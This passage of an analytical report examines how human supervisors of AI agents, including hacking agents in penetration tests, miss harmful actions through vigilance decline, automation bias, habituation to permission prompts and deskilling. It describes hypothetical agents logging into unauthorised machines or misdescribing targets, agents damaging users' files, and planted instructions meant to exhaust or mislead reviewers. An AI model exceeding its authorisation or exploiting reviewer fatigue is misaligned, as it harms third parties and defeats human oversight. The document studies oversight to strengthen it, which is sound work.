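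Klein and Feltmate expect that no single theory will explain every case of the vigilance decrement, which seems likely to be true for people supervising agents too. A supervisor may be bored while a long scan runs and overloaded a minute later. Giving the supervisor less to do would help only with the overload.

### Experiments with network defence tasks

In their review, Guidetti and colleagues found only three vigilance tasks that imitate a security console, all belonging to the US Air Force. In the first, by McIntire and colleagues, 20 military and civilian participants each completed four 40-minute sessions. They watched for three suspicious network addresses they had memorised and for network traffic crossing a red line on a graph. Their performance fell over time, and their blinking and pupils changed as it fell. Citing this experiment, Guidetti and colleagues write that an analyst's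 ability to spot threats can start to decline in under 20 minutes.

Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues (2016), in *Cyber Vigilance*, tested how display speed and the rarity of attacks affect detection. Their 24 volunteers watched a list of network addresses and port numbers for 40 minutes as new entries appeared at the top. If a new entry matched one already in its column, participants had three seconds to press the space bar. The list updated 8 or 16 times a minute, and 5% or 20% of updates contained a match, with six people assigned to each of the four combinations.

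Across all groups, participants caught about 80% of the matches in each of the first three ten-minute periods and 69% in the last. The groups differed a great deal:

| Updates a minute | Updates with a match | Caught in first 10 minutes | Caught in last 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5% | 88% | 75% |
| 8 | 20% | 96% | 80% |
| 16 | 5% | 60% | 44% |
| 16 | 20% | 77% | 78% |

Pace affected detection more than time on task did. Doubling the pace lowered the detection rate by 22 percentage points on average, while the drop in the last ten minutes was about 11 points. People in the fast group with few matches missed 40% of them from the start, when they were fresh. That group's task is also the closest to supervising agents, though a log from forty agents, at four actions a second, would move 15 times as fast.

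The groups were small, and 60% and 44% amount to 29 and 21 matches out of 48. Detection fell by different amounts in each group, but these differences weren't statistically significant. Sawyer and colleagues also acknowledge that software could easily have found these matches, but they used the matches to represent a new kind of attack that no software yet recognises.

Guidetti and colleagues conclude that all three tasks are oversimplified and out of date. The tasks fit on one monitor, while real analysts use several, and require almost none of an analyst's skills. They also last only 40 minutes, but military cyber defenders in one survey worked 10.5 hours a day with very few breaks. The experiments show that the decrement can occur with network data, but they are a poor guide to its size on the job.

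The same researchers then built a more realistic task, described in *The WACDT, a modern vigilance task for network defense* (Guidetti, Speelman and Bouhlas, 2023). The task spreads the work over three screens and includes jobs such as rating the priority of security alerts. Participants got better over time when the task stayed at its hardest settings throughout, but their performance declined when the researchers raised the difficulty during the session. The decline is hard to interpret, because a task that keeps getting harder would lower anyone's score, however alert they were. The improvement is more surprising, although participants may still have been learning the task.

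### When attacks become rarer

The rarest signal that Sawyer and colleagues tested was one event in twenty, and they think real attacks are probably much rarer. *Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018) tested a rate of one in a hundred. Each participant handled 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks, and attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. The study was small, with 33 participants (all students, according to the security company Kaspersky), and each person at the 1% rate saw only three attacks. But the result agrees with a large body of research on the prevalence effect in visual search, where people miss more targets when targets are rare.

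People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and much of this effect seems to come from their criterion, meaning how readily they report a target. Klein and Feltmate describe a 1969 experiment in which people looked for a slightly larger disk in a row of six, and between 2% and 36% of the rows contained one. Both hits and false alarms rose when targets were more common, as one would expect if people had become readier to respond. People also tend to give up on each search sooner when targets are rare.

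A possible remedy is to make bad cases seem more common than they are. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes a field experiment in which people look for cancerous cells in images of blood. Some images have known answers, and people get feedback on them. The researchers vary how many of these images show cancer, leaving the others unchanged, to see whether people's decisions shift. Planted test cases could also make bad cases seem more common to supervisors of agents, but they would lead to more false alarms.

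Sawyer and Hancock found that the more attacks software filters out, the more likely a person is to miss those that remain, which they call the "prevalence paradox". Supervisors of agents that rarely misbehave are in the same position. Suppose a new model makes harmful actions ten times rarer, which lowers the supervisor's catch rate from 60% to 40%. The supervisor now prevents a fifteenth as much harm, so the case for paying someone to watch the model is much weaker. The new model is still well worth having, because the total harm that gets through falls by 85%.

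Attackers can also exploit the effect. Guidetti and colleagues describe "prevalence denial" attacks, which flood a security team with harmless alerts to wear down its attention before the real attack begins. Forty agents doing legitimate work would produce a similar flood of alerts without anyone intending it.

### Evidence from real work

The largest study of vigilance in real work found no decline in detection. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) analysed how 360 experts read the mammograms of more than a million women in England. Cancer was about as rare as the attacks in the 1% email group. The experts found as many cancers at the end of a run of 200 cases as at the start, even though the run would have taken most of them over two hours. As the run went on, they worked faster, and the share of women they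 recalled for further tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%, mostly because they raised fewer false alarms.

The experts seem to have adopted a stricter criterion without doing harm. They had begun by recalling women on very slight evidence, so becoming stricter mainly reduced false alarms. In a similar Norwegian study of 610,104 women, false alarms fell by 19% over the first 100 cases, but the number of cancers found also fell, by 5%. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that the Norwegian readers may have started from a stricter criterion, so a similar shift made them miss some real cancers.

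They found only four earlier studies of the decrement in real work, including the Norwegian one. A wartime report found a decline among radar operators after 30 to 45 minutes, but a later study of 16 air traffic radar operators found none. Airport baggage screeners who worked for up to an hour caught as many simulated threats as those who stopped after 20 minutes, although their detection began to decline over time when bags came quickly. On this evidence, the decrement is smaller in real work than in the laboratory, at least for skilled people who control their own pace.

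Other studies of professionals are less encouraging. *Fatigue in radiology* describes a study in which trainee radiologists on shifts of more than ten hours had a serious error rate of 2% in the last two hours, compared with 1% earlier. An analysis of nearly three million scans also found more serious errors in longer shifts and under heavier workloads. But both results concern fatigue over a whole day, so they don't contradict the mammogram study. In *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment*, Sebastiani, Di Flumeri and colleagues (2020) describe a study that more closely resembles supervising agents. They tested students on a reaction task and ten professional air traffic controllers on a 45-minute simulation that ran almost entirely by itself. They report that performance fell as vigilance did.

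### What carries over to supervising agents

In *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks*, Montañez, Golob and Xu (2020) note that laboratory vigilance tasks are mostly boring and undemanding, and that it is still unclear whether their results apply to busy office work. Agent logs are more interesting than Mackworth's clock because they vary from line to line and an expert can follow an attack through them. This should help to hold attention.

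Mackworth's observers knew exactly what they were looking for, but a supervisor has to recognise a violation that may take a form nobody has anticipated, perhaps in a line that would be acceptable on another machine. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which treats the monitoring of AI systems as signal detection, stresses that the relevant cues have to be accessible, observable and timely. If the screen doesn't show that an address belongs to a supplier, the supervisor's sensitivity to a violation involving that address is close to zero from the first minute.

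Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think several advantages may explain the mammogram readers' results. Each image stayed on the screen until the reader had decided, and the readers chose when to take breaks. A supervisor in the loop works in a similar way if the queue is short. A supervisor on the loop watches a moving stream, much like the radar screen or the list of addresses that Sawyer and colleagues used. The decrement is therefore likely to be worse for the supervisor on the loop, who would oversee most of the forty agents' actions.

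Making an agent wait for approval doesn't guarantee that the person approving is paying attention. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people who work with AI agents said they had kept prompting them and approving their actions without really thinking about the content. Some had decided the task wasn't worth more effort, while others noticed only afterwards that they had stopped paying attention.

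Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, as a sign that attention may be fading. But shorter reviews can also mean that someone has settled into the work. In the mammogram study, experts cut their average time per case from 74 seconds to 55 and found just as many cancers. A falling rate of refusals over a session is also ambiguous, since it could reflect a higher criterion for refusing, growing trust in the agent, or fewer bad requests. To tell these explanations apart, an organisation has to know which of the approved actions were harmful.

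## Accepting what the agent proposes: automation bias and habituation

Researchers can identify mistaken approvals by planting bad actions and seeing which ones people let through. Several groups did this in 2025 and 2026 with security analysts, software testers and programmers, who let through between 46% and 86% of the bad actions, depending on the experiment. It is harder to tell why, since someone may approve a bad action out of habit, because the agent is usually right and checking seems a waste of time, or because they checked carefully and saw nothing wrong.

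### Omission and commission errors

People who rely on an automated aid make an omission error when they miss a problem because the aid didn't flag it, and a commission error when they act on the aid's wrong advice. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers had already found both errors in aviation and monitoring tasks with older, non-AI systems.

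Suppose the forty agents in the penetration test refer 75 actions an hour to the supervisor and carry out the rest without asking. One agent logs in to a supplier's machine without referring the action, and the supervisor makes an omission error by not checking the log because nothing came up for approval. Another agent asks to log in to a machine that it wrongly describes as the client's, and the supervisor makes a commission error by believing the description and approving the login. Supervisors on the loop mostly risk omission errors, while those in the loop mostly risk commission errors.

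Researchers used to treat complacency, meaning poor monitoring of an automated system, separately from automation bias, which they saw as a special case of biased decision-making. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) argues that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. Complacency appears when people's manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. For example, someone who has a report to write will attend to it instead of monitoring a machine that usually works. Automation bias depends on similar processes, because a machine's advice also affects where people look and how closely.

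On this account, a busy supervisor whose agent is usually right can make either error without being lazy or gullible. Parasuraman and Manzey also conclude that experts are susceptible as well as novices, that simple practice doesn't cure complacency, and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. Automation bias can affect teams too, so adding a second supervisor isn't an obvious solution.

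The claim about experts may be too strong. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that showed automation bias and four that didn't. All four tested experts on tasks that suited their work, and the studies that found bias under similar conditions found much less of it. Five of the nine used workers from Amazon's crowdwork site, who had no stake in the task and a reason to finish quickly. The supervisor of a penetration test is an expert with a stake in the result, so experiments on professionals in their own field should be a better guide than experiments on crowdworkers.

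### Security analysts and a phishing agent

In many large companies, employees report suspicious emails and analysts in the security operations centre decide which ones are malicious. Microsoft sells an agent that makes the first judgement. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested this agent with 167 professional security analysts, who each judged 25 real emails that Microsoft employees had reported.

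A control group of 52 worked without the agent and got their emails in random order. An "Aware" group of 56 saw the agent's verdict on each email with a short justification, and the emails it classified as malicious came first. A "Blind" group of 59 got the emails in the agent's order but saw no verdicts and didn't know an agent was involved.

The agent had made no mistakes on the 93 emails in the collection, so Bono planted some. To create a wrongly cleared email, the researchers took a malicious one, changed the verdict to "not malicious" and attached a justification written for a harmless email. They gave the justification for a genuine Microsoft 365 message, for example, to a phishing message posing as Microsoft 365. Each analyst's queue contained one wrongly cleared email and one false alarm. The other 23 were four malicious emails that the agent had caught and 19 harmless ones that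 it had cleared. The researchers told the Aware group that the agent was right about 80% of the time when it called an email malicious and 95% of the time when it cleared one, which matched their queues exactly.

| Agent's verdict | Truth | Wrong answers, Aware group | Wrong answers, controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | 12% | 18% |
| Malicious | Harmless (planted error) | 54% | 48% |
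| Not malicious | Harmless | 14% | 35% |
| Not malicious | Malicious (planted error) | 46% | 17% |

Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts missed 46% of the malicious emails that it had wrongly cleared, while controls, who saw no verdict, missed 17%. Each queue contained one such email, so about 26 of 56 people missed it, compared with 9 of 52 controls. On the agent's false alarms, the Aware group was wrong slightly more often than the controls, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

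According to the trial's abstract, analysts "were not prone to rubber-stamping the agent's malicious verdicts". That wording is fair, because the Aware group was no more likely than the controls to confirm the agent's malicious verdicts and spent 53% more time on malicious emails. But the abstract omits the verdicts that analysts did tend to accept, and in the discussion Bono writes more broadly that analysts don't simply "rubber stamp" the agent's verdicts. The evidence on false alarms is also thin. Each analyst had only one, so the 6-point difference has a margin of error of roughly 19 points either way, and the trial can't rule out a substantial effect.

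The wrongly cleared emails are the closer comparison for supervisors of hacking agents, because an agent's request to run a command implies that the command is acceptable, just as a "not malicious" label on a phishing email implies that the email is safe.

On the emails that the agent had cleared, the Aware group had a hit rate of 54% and a false alarm rate of 14%, compared with 83% and 35% for the controls. In signal detection terms, the two groups could tell malicious emails from harmless ones almost equally well (d′ was about 1.2 for the Aware group and 1.3 for the controls), but the Aware group's criterion was much higher (about 0.5, compared with −0.3). Seeing a "not malicious" verdict made analysts demand much more evidence before they called an email malicious.

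This may have been sensible, because under the trial's scoring the best response to a "not malicious" verdict was to accept it without looking. Analysts earned four points for each malicious email they identified and one for each harmless one. At the error rates in the table, the Aware group would average about 18.5 points on the twenty emails that the agent had cleared, and the control group about 15.7. An analyst who agreed with the agent every time would have got 19.

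The controls would have done best if missing an email did more than 14 times as much harm as a false alarm. An unauthorised login to a supplier's machine could easily do more harm than 14 needless refusals. But harmful actions by a good agent are probably much rarer than one in twenty, and the rarer they are, the more false alarms a sceptical supervisor raises for each one caught. If one action in 1,000 were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, a missed harmful action would have to do more than 700 times as much harm as a false alarm. Ignoring the agent's opinion would then make sense only for very destructive actions, such as wiping a live database.

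Some of the gap between the groups may come from the order of the emails. In the Aware group's queues, the wrongly cleared email never came before sixth place, and all the other emails from that point on were harmless. The control group could see it at any point. The Blind group saw the emails in the same order as the Aware group, without the verdicts. Its results could therefore separate the effect of the order from the effect of the verdicts, but Bono leaves the group out of the breakdown by type of error.

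Bono concludes that analysts shouldn't review the emails that the agent clears, since they mostly agree with it. Skipping those emails accounts for about four-fifths of the agent's gain in productivity. This is a reasonable way to save time on phishing reports, though a company that sells the agent has an interest in recommending it. But the Aware group still caught more than half of the agent's planted misses, and nobody would catch any of them if analysts skipped the emails it cleared.

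### One dangerous command

Approving an agent's commands usually takes less thought than judging an email, and a mistake can do much more harm. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked with Claude Code and approved or refused its commands. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The command never ran, whatever the tester decided.

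Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automated reviewer, software that allows or blocks commands in a person's place, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also gives the number of cases in which one caught what the other missed, from which the rest follow:

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the reviewer missed (about 5%). Requiring both to approve each command would have given a combined catch rate of 89.6%, barely higher than the reviewer's alone. People might do better as a second check if the reviewer left them fewer prompts to answer, but this experiment didn't test that.

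Habituation is a weakening response to a repeated prompt. The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed the same. Habituation would produce this pattern. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who reached a fiftieth prompt may have been quicker to approve commands from the start. Fatigue or the vigilance decrement could also have contributed.

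The setting makes the 13.6% hard to apply elsewhere. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had nothing of their own to lose, and they could reasonably have assumed they couldn't damage anything important in a study. They also knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which might have made them more careful than usual.

A supervisor of hacking agents would normally have more at stake, but the dangerous commands would be harder to spot. A command to copy a password file stands out when the agent is supposed to be fixing a web page, but it is routine in a penetration test, where the supervisor has to know whose passwords they are to judge whether the command is dangerous.

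Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish the result. The article announced that the automated reviewer would become the default for most individual and team accounts, which the company says lets its models work for longer without interruption. The article doesn't report how many harmless commands the reviewer blocked during the experiment, which matters because a reviewer that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live infrastructure. The company presumably expects them to pay more attention in those cases and catch more than one dangerous command in seven.

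Anthropic also compared the two kinds of approval in real use, looking at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. A model graded the harm. Users chose how to approve actions, so the people and tasks in the two groups may have differed.

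### Permission prompts, plans and ways around them

In ordinary use, Claude Code's users refuse 3% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Users are therefore willing to say no to an agent, and the type of request seems to affect how often they do. A plausible reason is that requests differ in how much information they give the user. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), plans are among the most informative things that agents show people for approval, while the usual permission prompt, a raw command on a single line, is among the least.

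Users may reject a plan that isn't dangerous, because they prefer a different software library or because they realise on reading it that they asked for the wrong thing. Plans are also less frequent than prompts and come at a natural break in the work, so people have more time for each and less opportunity to get used to them. Neither percentage measures the share of bad proposals that people catch, because nobody knows how many of the plans or prompts deserved refusal.

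Users who reject 39% of plans are probably reading them, and a supervisor who reads a hacking agent's plan can keep the payroll system off its list of targets. But the plan can't specify commands that depend on what the agent finds later, so a supervisor who reviews plans carefully may still approve commands carelessly.

Many users bypass permission prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have at some point turned off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Nearly half of command-line users have written rules that approve some commands in advance, and most of these rules are broad enough to let the agent run almost anything.

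Smaller studies suggest that people often do this to get rid of the prompts. In a survey of 16 people for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

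Better attention wouldn't solve the whole problem, because some prompts give people too little information to judge what they're approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31 the user had approved a prompt that didn't show what the command would do to their files (a few reports involved both). One prompt asked for permission to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine, but the command runs whatever code is in the file, and the prompt didn't show that code.

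### Code reviewers who approve more over time

Reviewing an agent's finished code is slower than approving its commands, and reviewers can usually see the full change. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs that reviewers of such code become less careful. The study covered 11,429 reviews over about seven months by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten changes that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects.

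Yu and colleagues found that the approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier part of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later part. When they pooled all the reviews and ordered them by each reviewer's experience, the rate rose from 28% in the first tenth to 42% in the last. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between those tenths, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. About half of the reviewers approved more of the agents' code over time, while 28% approved less.

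The researchers used human-written code from the same projects as a comparison. In January 2025, reviewers approved 31% of changes by agents and 38% of changes by people. By June, the approval rate for agents' changes had risen and the rate for people's had fallen, leaving the agents' rate about 10 percentage points higher. This makes it unlikely that reviewers had become more lenient about all code.

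The agents may have improved, so the rise doesn't show that reviewers had become careless. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of the quality of the agents' code and that all the main agents in the study received updates during the period. They give three possible explanations for the rise: growing trust based on good experience, a backlog that reviewers eventually cleared by approving things, and habituation.

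They favour habituation, mainly because reviewers who approved more also commented less. They argue that reviewers who had only come to trust the agents more would have kept inspecting the code as thoroughly as before. But the number of comments depends on how many problems reviewers find as well as on their effort. Better code would get more approvals and fewer comments even from a reviewer who read every line.

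A second, stronger argument is that, in models fitted to individual reviewers, approval tended to be more closely related to how many reviews a person had done than to the date. If improving agents were the whole explanation, the date should have mattered more. But the two effects are hard to separate, because each reviewer's experience increases over time and half of the reviewers had done at most 17 reviews.

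The median time from submitting a change to its review also rose, from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Yu and colleagues suggest that reviewers may have had a growing backlog, which would favour the second explanation, but the figure includes time when nobody was looking at the code. Even in the last tenth of their reviews, reviewers gave approval less than half the time, far below the 97% approval rate for permission prompts.

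### Habituation or earned trust

Supervisors have good reason to check an agent less closely as it improves, because each check takes the same effort but prevents less harm. The phishing analysts knew how reliable the agent was, and by the trial's scoring they were right to accept its judgment when they were unsure.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic data suggesting that experienced users let agents act without approval more often than newer users do, but also interrupt them more often. The interruptions suggest that experienced users are still paying attention, and they may have moved from approving single steps to watching the overall direction. However, the data doesn't show whether they interrupted at the right moments, and an interruption can come too late to prevent harm that an approval prompt would have stopped.

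The testers in the 1,053-person experiment are better evidence for habituation. The agent didn't become any safer between the first prompt and the fiftieth. Fifty harmless prompts are some evidence that the next one will be harmless, which might justify less effort on a borderline case, but the planted command was clearly dangerous. Anyone who read and understood it had strong evidence against it, however good the agent's record was, so the later testers probably weren't reading.

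Yet habituation during the session can explain only a small part of the result, because about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early on. Some may have formed the habit earlier, in their own work with agents, and others may not have cared what happened in a test environment. Shorter sessions might prevent the 12-percentage-point drop in the catch rate between early and late prompts, but supervisors would still catch only about 17% of dangerous commands.

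Earned trust also depends on finding out about mistakes. Suppose the supervisor of the forty agents approves a login to a supplier's machine without reading the request. Nothing breaks, the supplier doesn't notice, and the supervisor counts the request as harmless. After a month of such approvals, the agent's record looks excellent, partly because the supervisor hasn't been checking. A coder is somewhat more likely to discover an agent's mistakes, because some bad code eventually fails. Intrusions that break nothing can stay hidden for a long time, so trust in hacking agents is more likely to exceed what the evidence supports.

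A good record is also a poor guide to how an agent will behave when someone tries to subvert it. Hacking agents read files and web pages on machines that belong to other people, some of whom may have planted instructions there. The *Singapore Consensus* describes work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to exhaust a human reviewer with requests or to present harmless-looking summaries for approval. A supervisor who trusts the agent because it has behaved well for a month would be easier to deceive than one who had just started. This is a stronger reason than habituation not to relax supervision, because it applies even if the supervisor's trust was reasonable up to that point.

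Both explanations are probably true of most supervisors to some extent. When bad actions do limited damage and are soon discovered, as with many coding errors, it makes sense to let supervisors relax and to accept a few misses. We can't assume either condition holds for hacking agents, so a falling rate of refusals is more worrying with them, even if the agent really has improved.

### Checking without finding the fault

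People can also miss an agent's mistakes while working hard to find them. The interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* led to an experiment in which 36 people each used a coding agent for six short Python tasks. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it contained a mistake that made the supplied tests fail. In the remaining two, it contained a silent defect, meaning a mistake that the tests didn't detect. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions and that passing them didn't guarantee correct code.

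They fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 usable tasks, or 39%. The researchers traced where each attempt ended:

| Outcome | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied tests alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Checked for a plausible problem, but not the real one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but failed to fix it | 4 |
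| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In one task, the agent wrote code that added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Neither rerunning the example nor asking the agent in general terms to check its work would reveal the mistake. Participants had to think of testing a charge followed by an equal refund, and notice that the total wasn't zero.

Participants did some checking of their own in 65 of the 71 tasks, so few of these failures came from clicking "allow" without looking. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained (79%), participants still rated their confidence in the final code at 4 or 5 out of 5. A supervisor's assurance that they have checked an agent's work is therefore weak evidence that the work is sound.

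Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three, after they had seen their results from the first round. Feedback may have helped them target their checks better, but practice could also explain the improvement. A visible failure seemed to help only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with failing tests, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed a correct task in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is at most weak evidence that one correct task can cancel the effect of a failure.

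The experiment had no group that reviewed the same code without an agent, so it doesn't show how many of the misses were due to automation bias. People often overlook bugs in code written by colleagues too. Success also ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, so the overall rate depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

The largest of these experiments also suggests that trust is only part of the problem. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 crowdworkers to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves and planted the errors. Each person checked ten tables. The first three figures were all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the rest.

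This made no difference to how people judged the remaining seven tables. Bengio and colleagues cite other research in which early experience with a system strongly shaped later behaviour, and three tables may have been too few to build or destroy much trust. A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect either.

Participants who had to correct any figure they marked as wrong rejected fewer figures, as one would expect if people avoid extra work, and let more errors through. Bengio and colleagues report this as an example of automation bias. But these participants also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher than the other participants' (68%, compared with 66%). If supervisors must write an explanation to refuse an agent's request but can approve it with one keystroke, they will probably refuse fewer bad requests but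 also fewer legitimate ones.

People with a favourable attitude to AI missed more errors and were less accurate than sceptics. Beck and colleagues suggest that organisations should consider these attitudes when choosing reviewers. But the experiment gave sceptics an advantage, because four of the seven figures that counted towards the results were wrong. With an agent that is right 99% of the time, the same suspicion would mostly produce false alarms.

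The kind of error mattered more than any of this. Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required understanding the rules for what counts as a valid figure, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen. They spent an average of 55 seconds on a table whether they got it right or wrong. A supervisor who doesn't understand what a command does is in a similar position, and being more suspicious of the agent won't help much.

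## How supervisors lose the skill to judge the work

A supervisor who understands an agent's commands today may not understand them in two years, because the agent has taken over the work the supervisor learned from. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described the same problem in industrial plants, where computers were replacing people who had run the machinery by hand.

### Bainbridge's argument

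A designer who thinks operators are unreliable will automate as much as possible. The operator keeps the tasks the designer couldn't work out how to automate, and also has to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

Taking over requires skill, and skills fade when people don't use them. In Bainbridge's example, an experienced operator moves a plant to a new output level smoothly, in a few actions. An inexperienced one overshoots, corrects and overshoots again, and can't easily tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault or from their own poor control. An expert who has only watched for a long time may be inexperienced again. Operators also tend to take over when something has gone wrong, which takes more skill than usual.

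Operators who only monitor the machine need skill too. If a company installed a computer because it makes better decisions than people, nobody can check each decision in real time. Operators can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable, and they learned what is acceptable by running the plant. Bainbridge mentions a concern that the automated plants of the time depended on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations of operators wouldn't have.

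The better the automation works, the less practice operators get. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training. A company that buys agents to save on labour probably hasn't budgeted for that training.

How far the argument applies to hacking agents depends on what happens when they stop. Bainbridge distinguishes plants that can be shut down from systems that someone has to keep under control, such as an aircraft in flight. A penetration test can usually be stopped safely, so its supervisor only needs enough skill to know when to halt the agents. A defender whose agent fails during an attack is more like a pilot, and needs enough skill to take over.

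### Manual skill, knowledge and awareness

Bainbridge separates three things operators can lose. One is manual skill, which for a penetration tester means running the tools by hand. Another is long-term knowledge, such as what a command will do to an old database server. The third is a picture of what the system is doing now, which later researchers call situation awareness. For the supervisor of the forty agents, that means knowing which machines the agents have reached and whose passwords they hold. A tester with twenty years' experience loses this picture over a lunch break but keeps the skill and the knowledge.

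A supervisor's sense of what the system is doing takes time to rebuild. Bainbridge notes that manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. In that time, the forty agents would take 3,600 to 7,200 actions.

Endsley and Kiris studied this loss by automating a navigation task with an expert system, a program that makes decisions in a specialist's place. When the program failed, people with poorer awareness of the situation took longer to decide what to do. The researchers thought awareness most likely suffered because people had gone from working on the problem to passively receiving information. How much control people kept over the task also mattered.

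The "out-of-the-loop" performance problem can also affect a supervisor who approves every action. Someone who clicks "allow" 75 times an hour may have no idea where the agents are in the network.

### Airline pilots

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested how well 16 working Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, could fly without their usual automation. The pilots flew in a simulator with different systems switched off while the researchers graded them and asked about every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight.

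The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact, even though only 2 of the 16 said they at least sometimes practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that tells pilots how to steer) turned off. When they flew the arrival that way, they strayed from 15% of their assigned speeds, compared with 8% on autopilot, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The 16 pilots did much worse when they had to navigate without the flight computer. All had trained to do this, but none still practised it. Only one completed the flight without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point where they had to break off the landing, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Nearly all could still work the radio navigation equipment. Their more serious errors came from failing to check the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next.

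The researchers also fed the pilots false instrument readings without warning. When the altimeter lagged, all 16 said something was wrong, but 12 still followed it away from their assigned altitude. When the airspeed readings failed, 15 set off the stall warning, and half of the pilots set it off at least four times. A supervisor could similarly notice a strange entry in an agent's log and still respond wrongly because they can't work out what caused it.

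The navigation errors probably reflect lost skill, since the pilots had once learned to navigate this way. But nobody tested them before they began using the automation, so the loss is an inference. Their trouble with faulty instruments is harder to classify. Three of the pilots didn't report much early training with puzzling readings, so some may never have had the skill.

The more often pilots' thoughts drifted, the more navigation errors they made (correlation 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who stop following what the automation is doing lose more of their skill, while those who keep following may retain it. If so, attentive supervision would be a form of practice. But the correlation comes from 16 pilots, and easily distracted pilots might make more errors however much they practise.

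### Endoscopists with and without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that could become cancerous. AI systems can mark possible growths on the video. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced such a system in late 2021. The clinics used it on some days and not others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI before and after its introduction.

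The 19 doctors averaged nearly 28 years' experience. In the three months before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without it. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

Poland also suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for, because the reason for the examination was unknown in 37% of cases. Even with the AI on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than before the AI was introduced. They may have lost more skill than the AI could make up for, but the later patients may also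 have had fewer adenomas.

If the AI did cause the drop, the doctors may have lost motivation rather than skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who come to rely on an AI become less motivated and less focused when they have to decide without it. A doctor who is less careful without the AI may still know what an adenoma looks like.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no such drop in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before using the AI and 27.2% after they stopped. Pedersen and colleagues think the Polish effect may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days.

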